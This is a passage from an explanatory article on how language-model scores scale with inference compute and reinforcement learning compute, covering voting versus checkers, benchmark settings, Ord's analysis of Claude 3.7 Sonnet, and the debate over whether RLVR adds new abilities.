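since (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them fail. Without a checker, the usual method is majority voting: the user takes the answer that appears most often. Voting helps only if the model is already more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

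Suppose a benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions. The model gets half of them right 70% of the time and the other half right 30% of the time, and it makes 11 attempts at each.

| | One attempt | Majority vote of 11 | Checker with 11 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 70% | 92% | almost 100% |
| Harder questions | 30% | 8% | 98% |
| Whole benchmark | 50% | 50% | 99% |

Both methods use eleven times the tokens of a single attempt. The checker almost doubles the score. Voting doesn't improve the overall score because it picks the answer the model gives most often, which is right on the easier questions but wrong on the harder ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show that when the model is right more than half the time on one half of the questions and less than half the time on the other, the voting score approaches 50% as the number of attempts grows, while the score with a perfect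 checker approaches 100%.

OpenAI's launch results for o1 show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, 64 attempts raised its score from 77.3% to 78.0%, though its biology score fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. The answer formats may explain part of the difference. An AIME answer can be any of a thousand numbers, so wrong answers can be spread widely enough for the correct one to win the vote with a small share. GPQA has only three wrong options per question, and a model can consistently choose the same one.

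OpenAI also had o1 make 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem and chose among them with a learned scoring function, which acts as an imperfect checker. This raised the score to 93%. If o1 had a 74% chance on every problem, a handful of attempts with a perfect checker would have solved nearly all of them. So either the scoring function made mistakes or o1 had almost no chance on some problems. Success rates do vary a great deal between problems. When Ellis-Mohr and colleagues fitted the results of several small open models on the MATH benchmark, they found a large group of problems with success rates near zero, and they allowed for some that a model never solves, however many attempts it makes.

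Programming contests check whether each submitted program is correct. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as human contestants. The system wrote many candidate programs, selected 50 to submit for each problem, and scored 213 points. Choosing the submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold.

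Whether it is better to use tokens on one long answer or several shorter ones depends on how reliable the model is. In the theory of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, a single chain works better when the model usually gets each step right. When the model usually gets steps wrong, it is better to try each step several times in parallel and continue from the best result, provided that something can identify the best. Separate short answers also need less attention computation than one long answer. Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave out repeated attempts, so the full returns to inference compute may be higher than his slope implies.

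### Harder problems and larger models

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) generated their own problems, which let them raise the difficulty by a known amount, as benchmarks seldom do. They used four simple tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, and looking up an item by its position in a list. Problem sizes ran from 2 items to 500, with 100 problems at each size. They tested five of the smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning solutions, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. An answer counted as wrong if the model was still reasoning after 75,000 tokens.

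For each model, the success rate fell roughly exponentially with problem size n:

success = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

Here "start" is the success rate on the smallest problems and "floor" is the rate on very large ones, which can be as high as 50% on a yes-or-no task because of guessing. The scale ν measures how large a problem the model can typically handle. On addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and about 364 for the largest. For a list of 100 numbers, the part of the success rate above the floor shrinks to 76% of its starting value in the largest model and to 2% in the smallest. We would expect this exponential decline if every extra number added the same small risk of a mistake. That risk would be about 4% per number for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest.

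The scale grew more slowly than model size. On addition, the clearest of the four tasks, it grew as the parameter count to the power 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters allowed lists about 1.6 times as long. On brackets and odd-or-even, the better-fitting version of the statistical model gave powers between 0.07 and 0.34, and several of the intervals include zero.

Correct answers grew longer with problem size in every model. On the look-up task, doubling the list made them 43 to 48% longer. For a given problem, though, their length hardly depended on how many parameters the model had. By the formula for inference compute, a correct answer from the 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 47 times the FLOP of one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The extra compute is worthwhile only on problems that the smaller model gets wrong.

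Laber and colleagues are cautious about extending this result. A few lines of code can solve the tasks perfectly, and the five models differ in more than size, since DeepSeek built the largest on Llama and the others on Qwen. All five learned to reason by imitating R1, which may be why their answers have similar lengths. Laber and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which accuracy on mathematics and logic problems peaked at some answer length and then declined, which does not fit the log-linear rule.

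### Fewer tokens for the same score

The number of tokens needed for a given score has fallen quickly. Epoch AI reports that on FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. This means that a in the formula has risen. On a benchmark with the 30-point slope, needing 8.6 times fewer tokens is equivalent to scoring 28 points higher with the same number.

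The saving in money was smaller because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more. Epoch estimates that the cost fell by a factor of about three over the eight months. The saving in FLOP is unknown because OpenAI has not published the size of either model, but it was also less than 8.6 times if the higher price reflects a larger model. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

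Several changes reduce the computation needed to reach a given score. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and cheaper small models can learn from the solutions of larger ones. Newer models can also solve harder problems without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) measures a question's difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens o3-mini needs to answer it. By that measure, the difficulty that leading models can handle without written reasoning has doubled about every 437 days.

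Ord worries that a company pays for long answers every time someone uses the model, so more users do not spread the cost as they do with training. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any fixed ability soon falls, although it warns that the decline could slow and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on larger models' solutions. Both can be right, because the tasks people want done keep getting longer, so the newest abilities are expensive even as older ones become cheaper. In *Think Fast*, questions that take a person ten times as long need about fifteen times as many tokens.

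### Scores and the settings behind them

If a score depends on how much a model writes, comparing two scores requires some information about the tokens used or the cost. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored about 68% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $1 per task, while GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51. At Ord's slope, doubling the spending adds 9 points, so Grok 4's lead of about two points is smaller than expected from its extra cost.

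The software around a model can affect its score even more than the length of its answers. ARC-AGI-3, the current version of the benchmark, consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's standard software. That software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it discarded the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced long records with summaries, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

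OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the score and the total cost at each effort level (costs to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard software | Score, reasoning kept | Cost, standard software | Cost, reasoning kept |
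|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The effort setting is a poor guide to cost. With the standard software, maximum effort cost about half as much as no reasoning, presumably because a model that plans poorly takes many more actions. Low effort scored worse than no reasoning. In this table, more compute did not always mean a higher score, since with either kind of software the best result cost less than the worst.

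ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It prefers the standard software for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same treatment. The other results show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Without that information, a reader could mistake Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% for the scores of two different models.

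## Splitting the gain between training and longer answers

OpenAI's launch figures compare o1 at its longest-thinking setting with ordinary answers from GPT-4o, so the 27-point gain on GPQA Diamond could have two sources. Reasoning training may let a model solve more problems with the same number of tokens. It also leads the model to write much more, and longer answers usually raise scores by themselves. The split matters because longer answers make every question more expensive.

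To separate the two effects, a tester needs a reasoning model, the model it came from, and scores for both at known answer lengths. DeepSeek released both V3 and R1, but according to Epoch AI, the finished V3 had already learned partly from an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model, which makes the comparison less clear. The most useful pair is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, describes the newer model as an ordinary language model and a reasoning model in one. Users can turn its "extended thinking" on or off, so a tester can change answer length without changing the model's parameters.

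### Two analyses of one pair

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI credited reasoning training with the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and longer answers with the further improvement when thinking was on. Each improvement was equivalent to roughly the same increase in pretraining compute. Ho and Berg noted that even with thinking off, 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so longer answers explain part of the improvement they credited to training. Turning thinking on multiplies the tokens by another 10 to 20.

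Two months later Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used Epoch's data to correct for this. For MATH Level 5, he plotted 3.7's score at each setting against its average number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. He then extended the line down to 3.5's token count, where it passes 6 points above 3.5's score. He estimates that training adds these 6 points at equal length. Moving up the line to 3.7's longest answers, which use about 30 times as many tokens, adds another 28 points. Longer answers therefore account for 28 of the 34 points, or 82%.

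In the log-linear formula for output tokens, training raised a by 6 points, and the slope b is

28 ÷ log₁₀(30) ≈ 28 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens

At that slope, writing two to three times as much adds 6 to 9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off should therefore score 12 to 15 points above 3.5, which is 35 to 44% of the total gain. Crediting that whole step to training gives a nearly even split, though Ho and Berg used a different unit. Ord credits training with only 6 of those points, or 18% of the total. Ord hardly disagrees with Ho and Berg about the data, and their results differ mainly because of the extra tokens 3.7 writes with thinking off.

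Ord did the same calculation for two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Total gain (points) | Training, at equal length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Longer answers probably matter least on GPQA Diamond because its questions depend more on knowledge.

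### What Ord's method assumes

Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes more than 3.5 at every setting, so Ord has to extend his line past the data to estimate its score at 3.5's length. This matters most on Mock AIME, where 3.5 scores close to zero. An S-shaped curve flattens near zero, so it would give 3.7 a higher estimate there than the straight line does and credit more of the gain to training. Ord acknowledges this, but says that training's share stays substantially smaller than that of longer answers whichever S-shaped curve he fits.

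Both analyses also assume that 3.7 is 3.5 with only reasoning training added. Anthropic's announcement gives this some support, since it calls 3.7 in its standard mode "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". But Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of 3.5's training data at April 2024 and the end of 3.7's at November 2024, and 3.7's system card also gives November. Anthropic therefore trained 3.7 on text from seven months that 3.5's training data did not cover. It has not disclosed whether it continued pretraining from 3.5's parameters or pretrained a new model.

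Ord argues that improvements to the pretrained model would only strengthen his conclusion, because they would explain some of the 6 points he credits to reinforcement learning. He is right about those 6 points, but a better pretrained model might also make better use of long answers. In that case, some of the 28 points he credits to longer answers would come from pretraining too.

Part of the result holds however the two models are related. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same parameters with thinking on and off, so its training cannot explain the difference between its scores in the two modes. By the calculation above, that difference is about 20 points on MATH Level 5, well over half of the total gain.

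A harder problem is that the two effects depend on each other. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, so the 28 points he attributes to longer answers required both the training and the tokens. To find out what the tokens would have achieved without the training, a tester would have to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet write answers 30 times as long as usual. If its score did not change, all 34 points would depend on training. If it gained 28 points, training would have contributed only 6. Ord's split shows how much of the gain a user has to keep paying for with every question, but not how much would exist without reasoning training.

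### Forcing answers to be longer or shorter

Researchers can approximate the missing experiment on open models. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

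They then controlled the length of the reasoning directly, using a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, their software ends it at a set number of tokens and makes the model give its best answer. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker that would end the reasoning and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
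|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After fine-tuning, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Budget forcing does not change the model's parameters, so the last 6.7 points on AIME 2024 come from controlling the length of the answers. This gain is only two problems out of 30, and the gains flattened out at six forced continuations, partly because the model can fall into repetitive loops. The 23 points from fine-tuning are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning taught the model both to write long chains of reasoning and to reason in a particular style.

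Extra tokens did not always help. When Muennighoff and colleagues forced the model to continue twice without adding a word, its AIME score stayed at 50.0% and its GPQA Diamond score fell from 57.6% to 55.1%. When they added "Wait" each time, the scores rose to 53.3% and 59.6%.

Muennighoff and colleagues also gave the original chat model more inference compute by taking a majority vote among up to 64 of its answers, but it still scored below the fine-tuned model on AIME 2024. This suggests that fine-tuning made additional tokens more useful, though voting is a weak test of what extra tokens can do. They think the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that 1,000 examples were enough to activate this ability. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version, s1.1, learned from R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's.

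*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports a more direct test of length, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to reason from R1's solutions. The researchers trained one version by reinforcement learning with a limit of 24,000 reasoning tokens, then raised its limit to 128,000. They trained another for only 150 steps of reinforcement learning with a limit of 96,000 tokens, and by the end its reasoning averaged up to 42,000 tokens. This second version scored higher on AIME problems than the first, even after the first version's limit was raised. In this case, the model had to train with long answers to benefit fully from them.

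Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, instead shortened a reasoning model's answers. They took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, and prefilled its reasoning section with one sentence to the effect that the thinking was finished. The model then went straight to its solution and used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens. On two collections of formal proofs, it did as well as it had with full reasoning. On the contest mathematics and programming tests, it scored lower than with full reasoning when given a single attempt. But on AIME problems and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, it still did much better than Qwen's ordinary chat model of the same size, so DeepSeek's fine-tuning had improved the model's short solutions too.

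Whether the reasoning section improves scores at equal answer length depends on that length. With about 700 tokens per answer, the model scored 51.3% without its reasoning section and 28.9% with it on problems from AMC 2023, a contest easier than the AIME. A limit that tight cuts off the reasoning before it reaches an answer. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with reasoning on a single attempt.

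A model may still reason with thinking turned off, which complicates any split that relies on the setting. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which has both modes, on AIME 2024. With thinking off, the model scored 24% and used an average of 4,062 tokens, which is already a long answer. With thinking on, it scored 63% and used 11,394. At the usual slope of 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, using 2.8 times as many would add about 13 points, a third of the actual gain. Switching modes therefore probably changed how the model reasoned as well as how much it wrote.

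The split also depends on how hard the questions are. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that thinking helps notably only on challenging problems, and that skipping it can be better on simple ones. For the same pair of models, longer answers would therefore account for little of the gain on a benchmark of easy problems and more of it on a harder benchmark.

### How far the base model gets with many attempts

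Another way to give a base model more inference compute is to let it try each problem many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems with checkable answers.

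Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is the score it would get with k attempts and a perfect checker. To estimate it for one problem, they generated n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A problem with four correct answers among 1,024 has a pass@1 of 0.4% but a pass@256 of 68%.

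One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The test sets were 821 other Omni-MATH problems and 500 MATH problems.

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
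| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the score for a single attempt on both tests. With 256 attempts, the trained model scored about the same as the base model at first, then fell behind as training continued. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming and on problems with images. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

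They conclude that reinforcement learning made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce, but added no new ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls this the distribution sharpening hypothesis, in which post-training concentrates probability on answers that were already plausible for the base model. This is believable because GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model has written.

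A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts helps only someone who can recognise the correct answer, so the result does not mean that it is as useful as the trained model. However, the gains on a single attempt may overstate the improvement in reasoning, because Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt and found that these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers without them.

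Other experiments support a similar conclusion without a perfect checker. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites parts of a base model's answer and favours versions to which the model assigns a higher probability. It uses more inference compute but no training. The final answers were nearly as good as those of a GRPO-trained model on mathematics, which that model was trained on, and sometimes better on other subjects. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that, across three benchmarks, steering a base model towards particular reasoning behaviours at suitable moments closed an average of about 76% of the gap to models trained by reinforcement learning. Steering closed less of the gap to models trained on another model's solutions.

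Yue and colleagues also found that a Qwen model DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts the models were given, so learning from a stronger model does seem to add new abilities. This limits what the s1 experiment and the one by Ma and colleagues can show about reinforcement learning, because both used models that had learned from another model's reasoning.

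### The dispute over new abilities

Pass@k can reward lucky guesses. On an AIME problem, 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of the base model's six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and for four of the trained model's six. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for programming results, because a guess almost never passes all the tests.

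*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applies a stricter measure to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and its trained version. On plain pass@k, the base model again caught up as attempts increased. When the researchers counted only solutions whose reasoning a language model had judged correct, the trained model scored higher. Its lead was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. But the checker was a small model distilled from R1, and it may have favored reasoning that resembled its own.

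A later paper, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), follows individual problems through the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The model learned to solve some problems it had not solved in 256 attempts, but as training went on, this gain was increasingly offset by problems it could no longer solve. When the researchers restricted training updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They presumably sorted the problems by earlier results, since a group with no correct answers gives GRPO nothing to reinforce.

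Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the losses worse, and in October 2026 *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) still described the question as "under active debate". *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training then widens it. In the Qwen run by Yue and colleagues, the range was still shrinking at step 450, which may have been too early to see a recovery. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that in the worst case, any method that learns from right-or-wrong rewards may need exponentially many graded answers to improve much on its base model. This result leaves room for large gains from a strong base model.

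### What outsiders can and cannot settle

Outsiders can measure how much a released model gains from longer answers, because its parameters stay the same. They cannot isolate the gain from reinforcement learning as cleanly by comparing one public reasoning model with the next, because each release may include other improvements that the calculation would credit to reinforcement learning. Ord notes that staff at the leading companies could do the analysis easily, since they have the same model from before and after reinforcement learning and can run both versions at any length.

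The open experiments control for those improvements, but they use much smaller models and shorter training runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, about 23 times as many as the longest run in the table from Yue and colleagues. Yue and colleagues say they do not know whether more reinforcement learning would eventually let a model surpass its base model. Ord's percentages are therefore estimates for one pair of models on three tests with checkable answers, and they may not apply to o1 or to the models of 2026.

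## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

Outsiders cannot test a leading model before and after its reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has published two charts of scores rising during that training. One is the launch chart for o1. Ord used its inference panel to find the slope of about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. Its training panel plots o1's AIME accuracy against RL compute, and that line rises about half as fast.

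### OpenAI's training curves

As Ord reads the training panel, 100 times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to about 66%, or about 16.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

OpenAI showed a longer curve in its launch video for o3 in April 2025. It plots accuracy on a different version of the AIME against training compute for o1 and o3, with compute on a logarithmic axis. o1's training covers a factor of 1,000 in compute, and o3's adds another factor of ten. Accuracy rises from about 26% to about 88% over these four tenfold increases, or about 15.5 points for each.

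The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI concluded that it was most likely RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. A model with that little total training compute, including pretraining, would probably have solved almost none of the problems.

Neither chart shows how long the answers were. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it trained, and if o1's did too, part of the rise in both charts comes from the extra inference compute.

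### Ord's 10,000-to-100 rule

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more inference compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 15 points, so the same 60-point gain takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more RL compute. That figure uses a rounded slope, and the slopes of 16.5 and 15.5 points give roughly 4,300 and 7,400 times.

By the same rule, ten times the RL compute adds about 15 points, as much as a model would gain from using √10 (about 3.2) times as many tokens. A model with ten times the RL compute should therefore reach a given score with about a third of the tokens.

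Ord checked this against charts in which OpenAI plotted its models' scores at several answer lengths. o3, which had ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. This second comparison is much weaker evidence because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. Both comparisons also count the effects of everything else that changed between releases, including better algorithms and training problems, as effects of RL compute.

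In February 2026 Epoch AI replied that the 10,000 figure deserved "a grain of salt". It objected that the o1 chart had no numbers on its axes, that Ord read the slopes off a handful of points, and that such slopes often depend on details outsiders can't see. The labelled version of the chart resolves only the first objection.

Epoch's main objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently for o1 and o3, because RL was such a small part of the total. Developers have probably improved their algorithms and training problems since then. If that doubled the slope to 30 points, 100 times more RL compute would help as much as 100 times more inference compute, and Ord's rule would no longer hold. To show that this is possible, Epoch cited an experiment in which a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much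 smaller scale than o1 or o3.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord on many points. It thinks extra inference compute is often more efficient than extra RL compute when a model can already solve a task by writing more. But it also thinks RL has made possible some long tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute.

### A curve with a ceiling

The experiment that Epoch cited comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study led from Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. Then they fitted a curve:

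pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
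|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| 8B model, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| 8B model, more answers per training step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, 17B active parameters | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about two points of each other, so the gap between 61.0% and 64.5% is probably real, but it is not much larger than the variation between runs.

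Khatri and colleagues tested whether small runs predict large ones by fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run with more answers per step and extending it to 100,000. The model's later scores fell close to the predicted line. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of the Scout run also predicted its scores up to 45,000, and the researchers got similar results when they doubled the length of several smaller runs.

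These tests were easier than they look because the forecasts covered stretches where the curve was almost flat. By the fitted formula, the 8B model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when the forecast began. The study therefore shows less about predicting the steep part of the curve. Even so, the choice of formula mattered. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, fitted to the same early data predicted that the 8B model would eventually solve every problem, but its pass rate levelled off near 65%.

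The fitted curves also rise over a much narrower range of compute than OpenAI's. With B between 1.65 and 1.92, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain as RL compute grows only 10 to 14 times, whereas OpenAI's line kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase. The most likely explanation is that the formula holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and developers can change both. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI may have added harder problems, allowed longer answers or improved its algorithm, any of which could have raised the ceiling before the model reached it.

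Khatri and colleagues found several such changes. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling of one early recipe from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it, although the model needed over four times the compute to get halfway to the ceiling. Most other changes affected how fast the model learned but hardly moved the ceiling. Some methods that did best with little compute fell behind with more, so a developer who compared them only on short runs could pick the wrong one.

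These results support Epoch AI's view that algorithms are important. However, the GRPO run in its example became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit, so some of the difference between the recipes comes from that instability. A developer that had already solved the problem might not see that part of the difference.

### What the ceiling depends on

In the table, the largest model has the highest ceiling. Scout overtook the 8B model with a sixth as much RL compute. The two models differ in more than size, but the result fits the view that RL works better on a stronger base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar finding for chess models pretrained on human play and then trained using RL with checkable rewards. More pretraining consistently raised the chance that a model would succeed at least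 once in many attempts.

Spending more compute on each problem helps only up to a point. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how best to divide a budget between the number of problems in each step, the number of answers to each problem and the number of steps:

total answers = problems per step × answers per problem × steps

They found that the best number of answers per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. In one set of experiments, 512 answers per problem was still the best choice when they tried 2,048. They expect this when the base model and the problems stay the same, which is also the condition for the ceiling in Khatri's formula.

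The extra answers mainly made the model more reliable on problems that the base model already solved 30 to 60% of the time, and helped it find rare correct solutions to problems that the base model solved at most 6% of the time. With 512 answers, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in each answer finds at least one correct solution 99% of the time. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes another way to deal with hard problems, in which the developer collects more worked solutions for those the model can't solve, fine-tunes the model on them, and starts reinforcement learning on a problem only once the model can solve it often enough.

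A ceiling can also come from the metric, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, avoided this by using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. They trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and counted the agent with the higher score on a level as the winner. Ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute on Starpilot and by 224 on Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent would beat one trained with a tenth of its compute about 80% of the time.

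This relation predicted ratings at up to 100 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, while the average game score did not extrapolate well. The agents were small networks that learned only by playing, so the slopes are not evidence about language models. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment has such a law. In Craftax, the best model size grew with the compute budget overall, but not consistently.

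### How much a model can learn from each answer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from RL compute. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the model can predict much of that from the preceding text and from how common each token is. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 new bits through most of pretraining.

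In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong grading, the model gets one grade for a whole answer, however long it is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the grade provides

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.47 when it is 10% and about 0.08 when it is 1%. With answers of 10,000 tokens, which Ord takes as typical of when o1 appeared, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Long software tasks can take a million output tokens, which widens the gap to about three million times. Training on a token takes about as many FLOP in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so the ratios per FLOP are roughly the same.

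Ord cautions that the numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that models may fall short of them by different amounts in the two kinds of training. A grade on the task a user cares about is also more useful than the exact wording of a web page comment. DeepSeek's results show how large this second effect can be. The correctness grades on R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers contain at most 5.3 million bits, about 0.7 megabytes, and they helped raise its AIME score by 62 points. V3's pretraining data provided about 5.5 terabytes, at 3 bits per token. So few bits can raise scores this much if, as Yue and colleagues concluded, they mostly teach a model which of its existing abilities to use.

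Ord thinks reinforcement learning will improve models less broadly than pretraining does. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that nobody chose to train it on, while reinforcement learning may improve it mainly on the tasks its developer selected. If he is right, benchmark gains from RL compute will carry over to untested subjects less than gains from pretraining did. He presents this as a hypothesis, and it can't be tested with AIME scores.

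A developer can give the model more information by grading parts of an answer. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) notes that a single right-or-wrong grade takes little compute but provides a weak signal, while using a second model to judge each step adds inference compute. The study counts that compute as part of the RL budget, so richer feedback has to be worth the extra compute.

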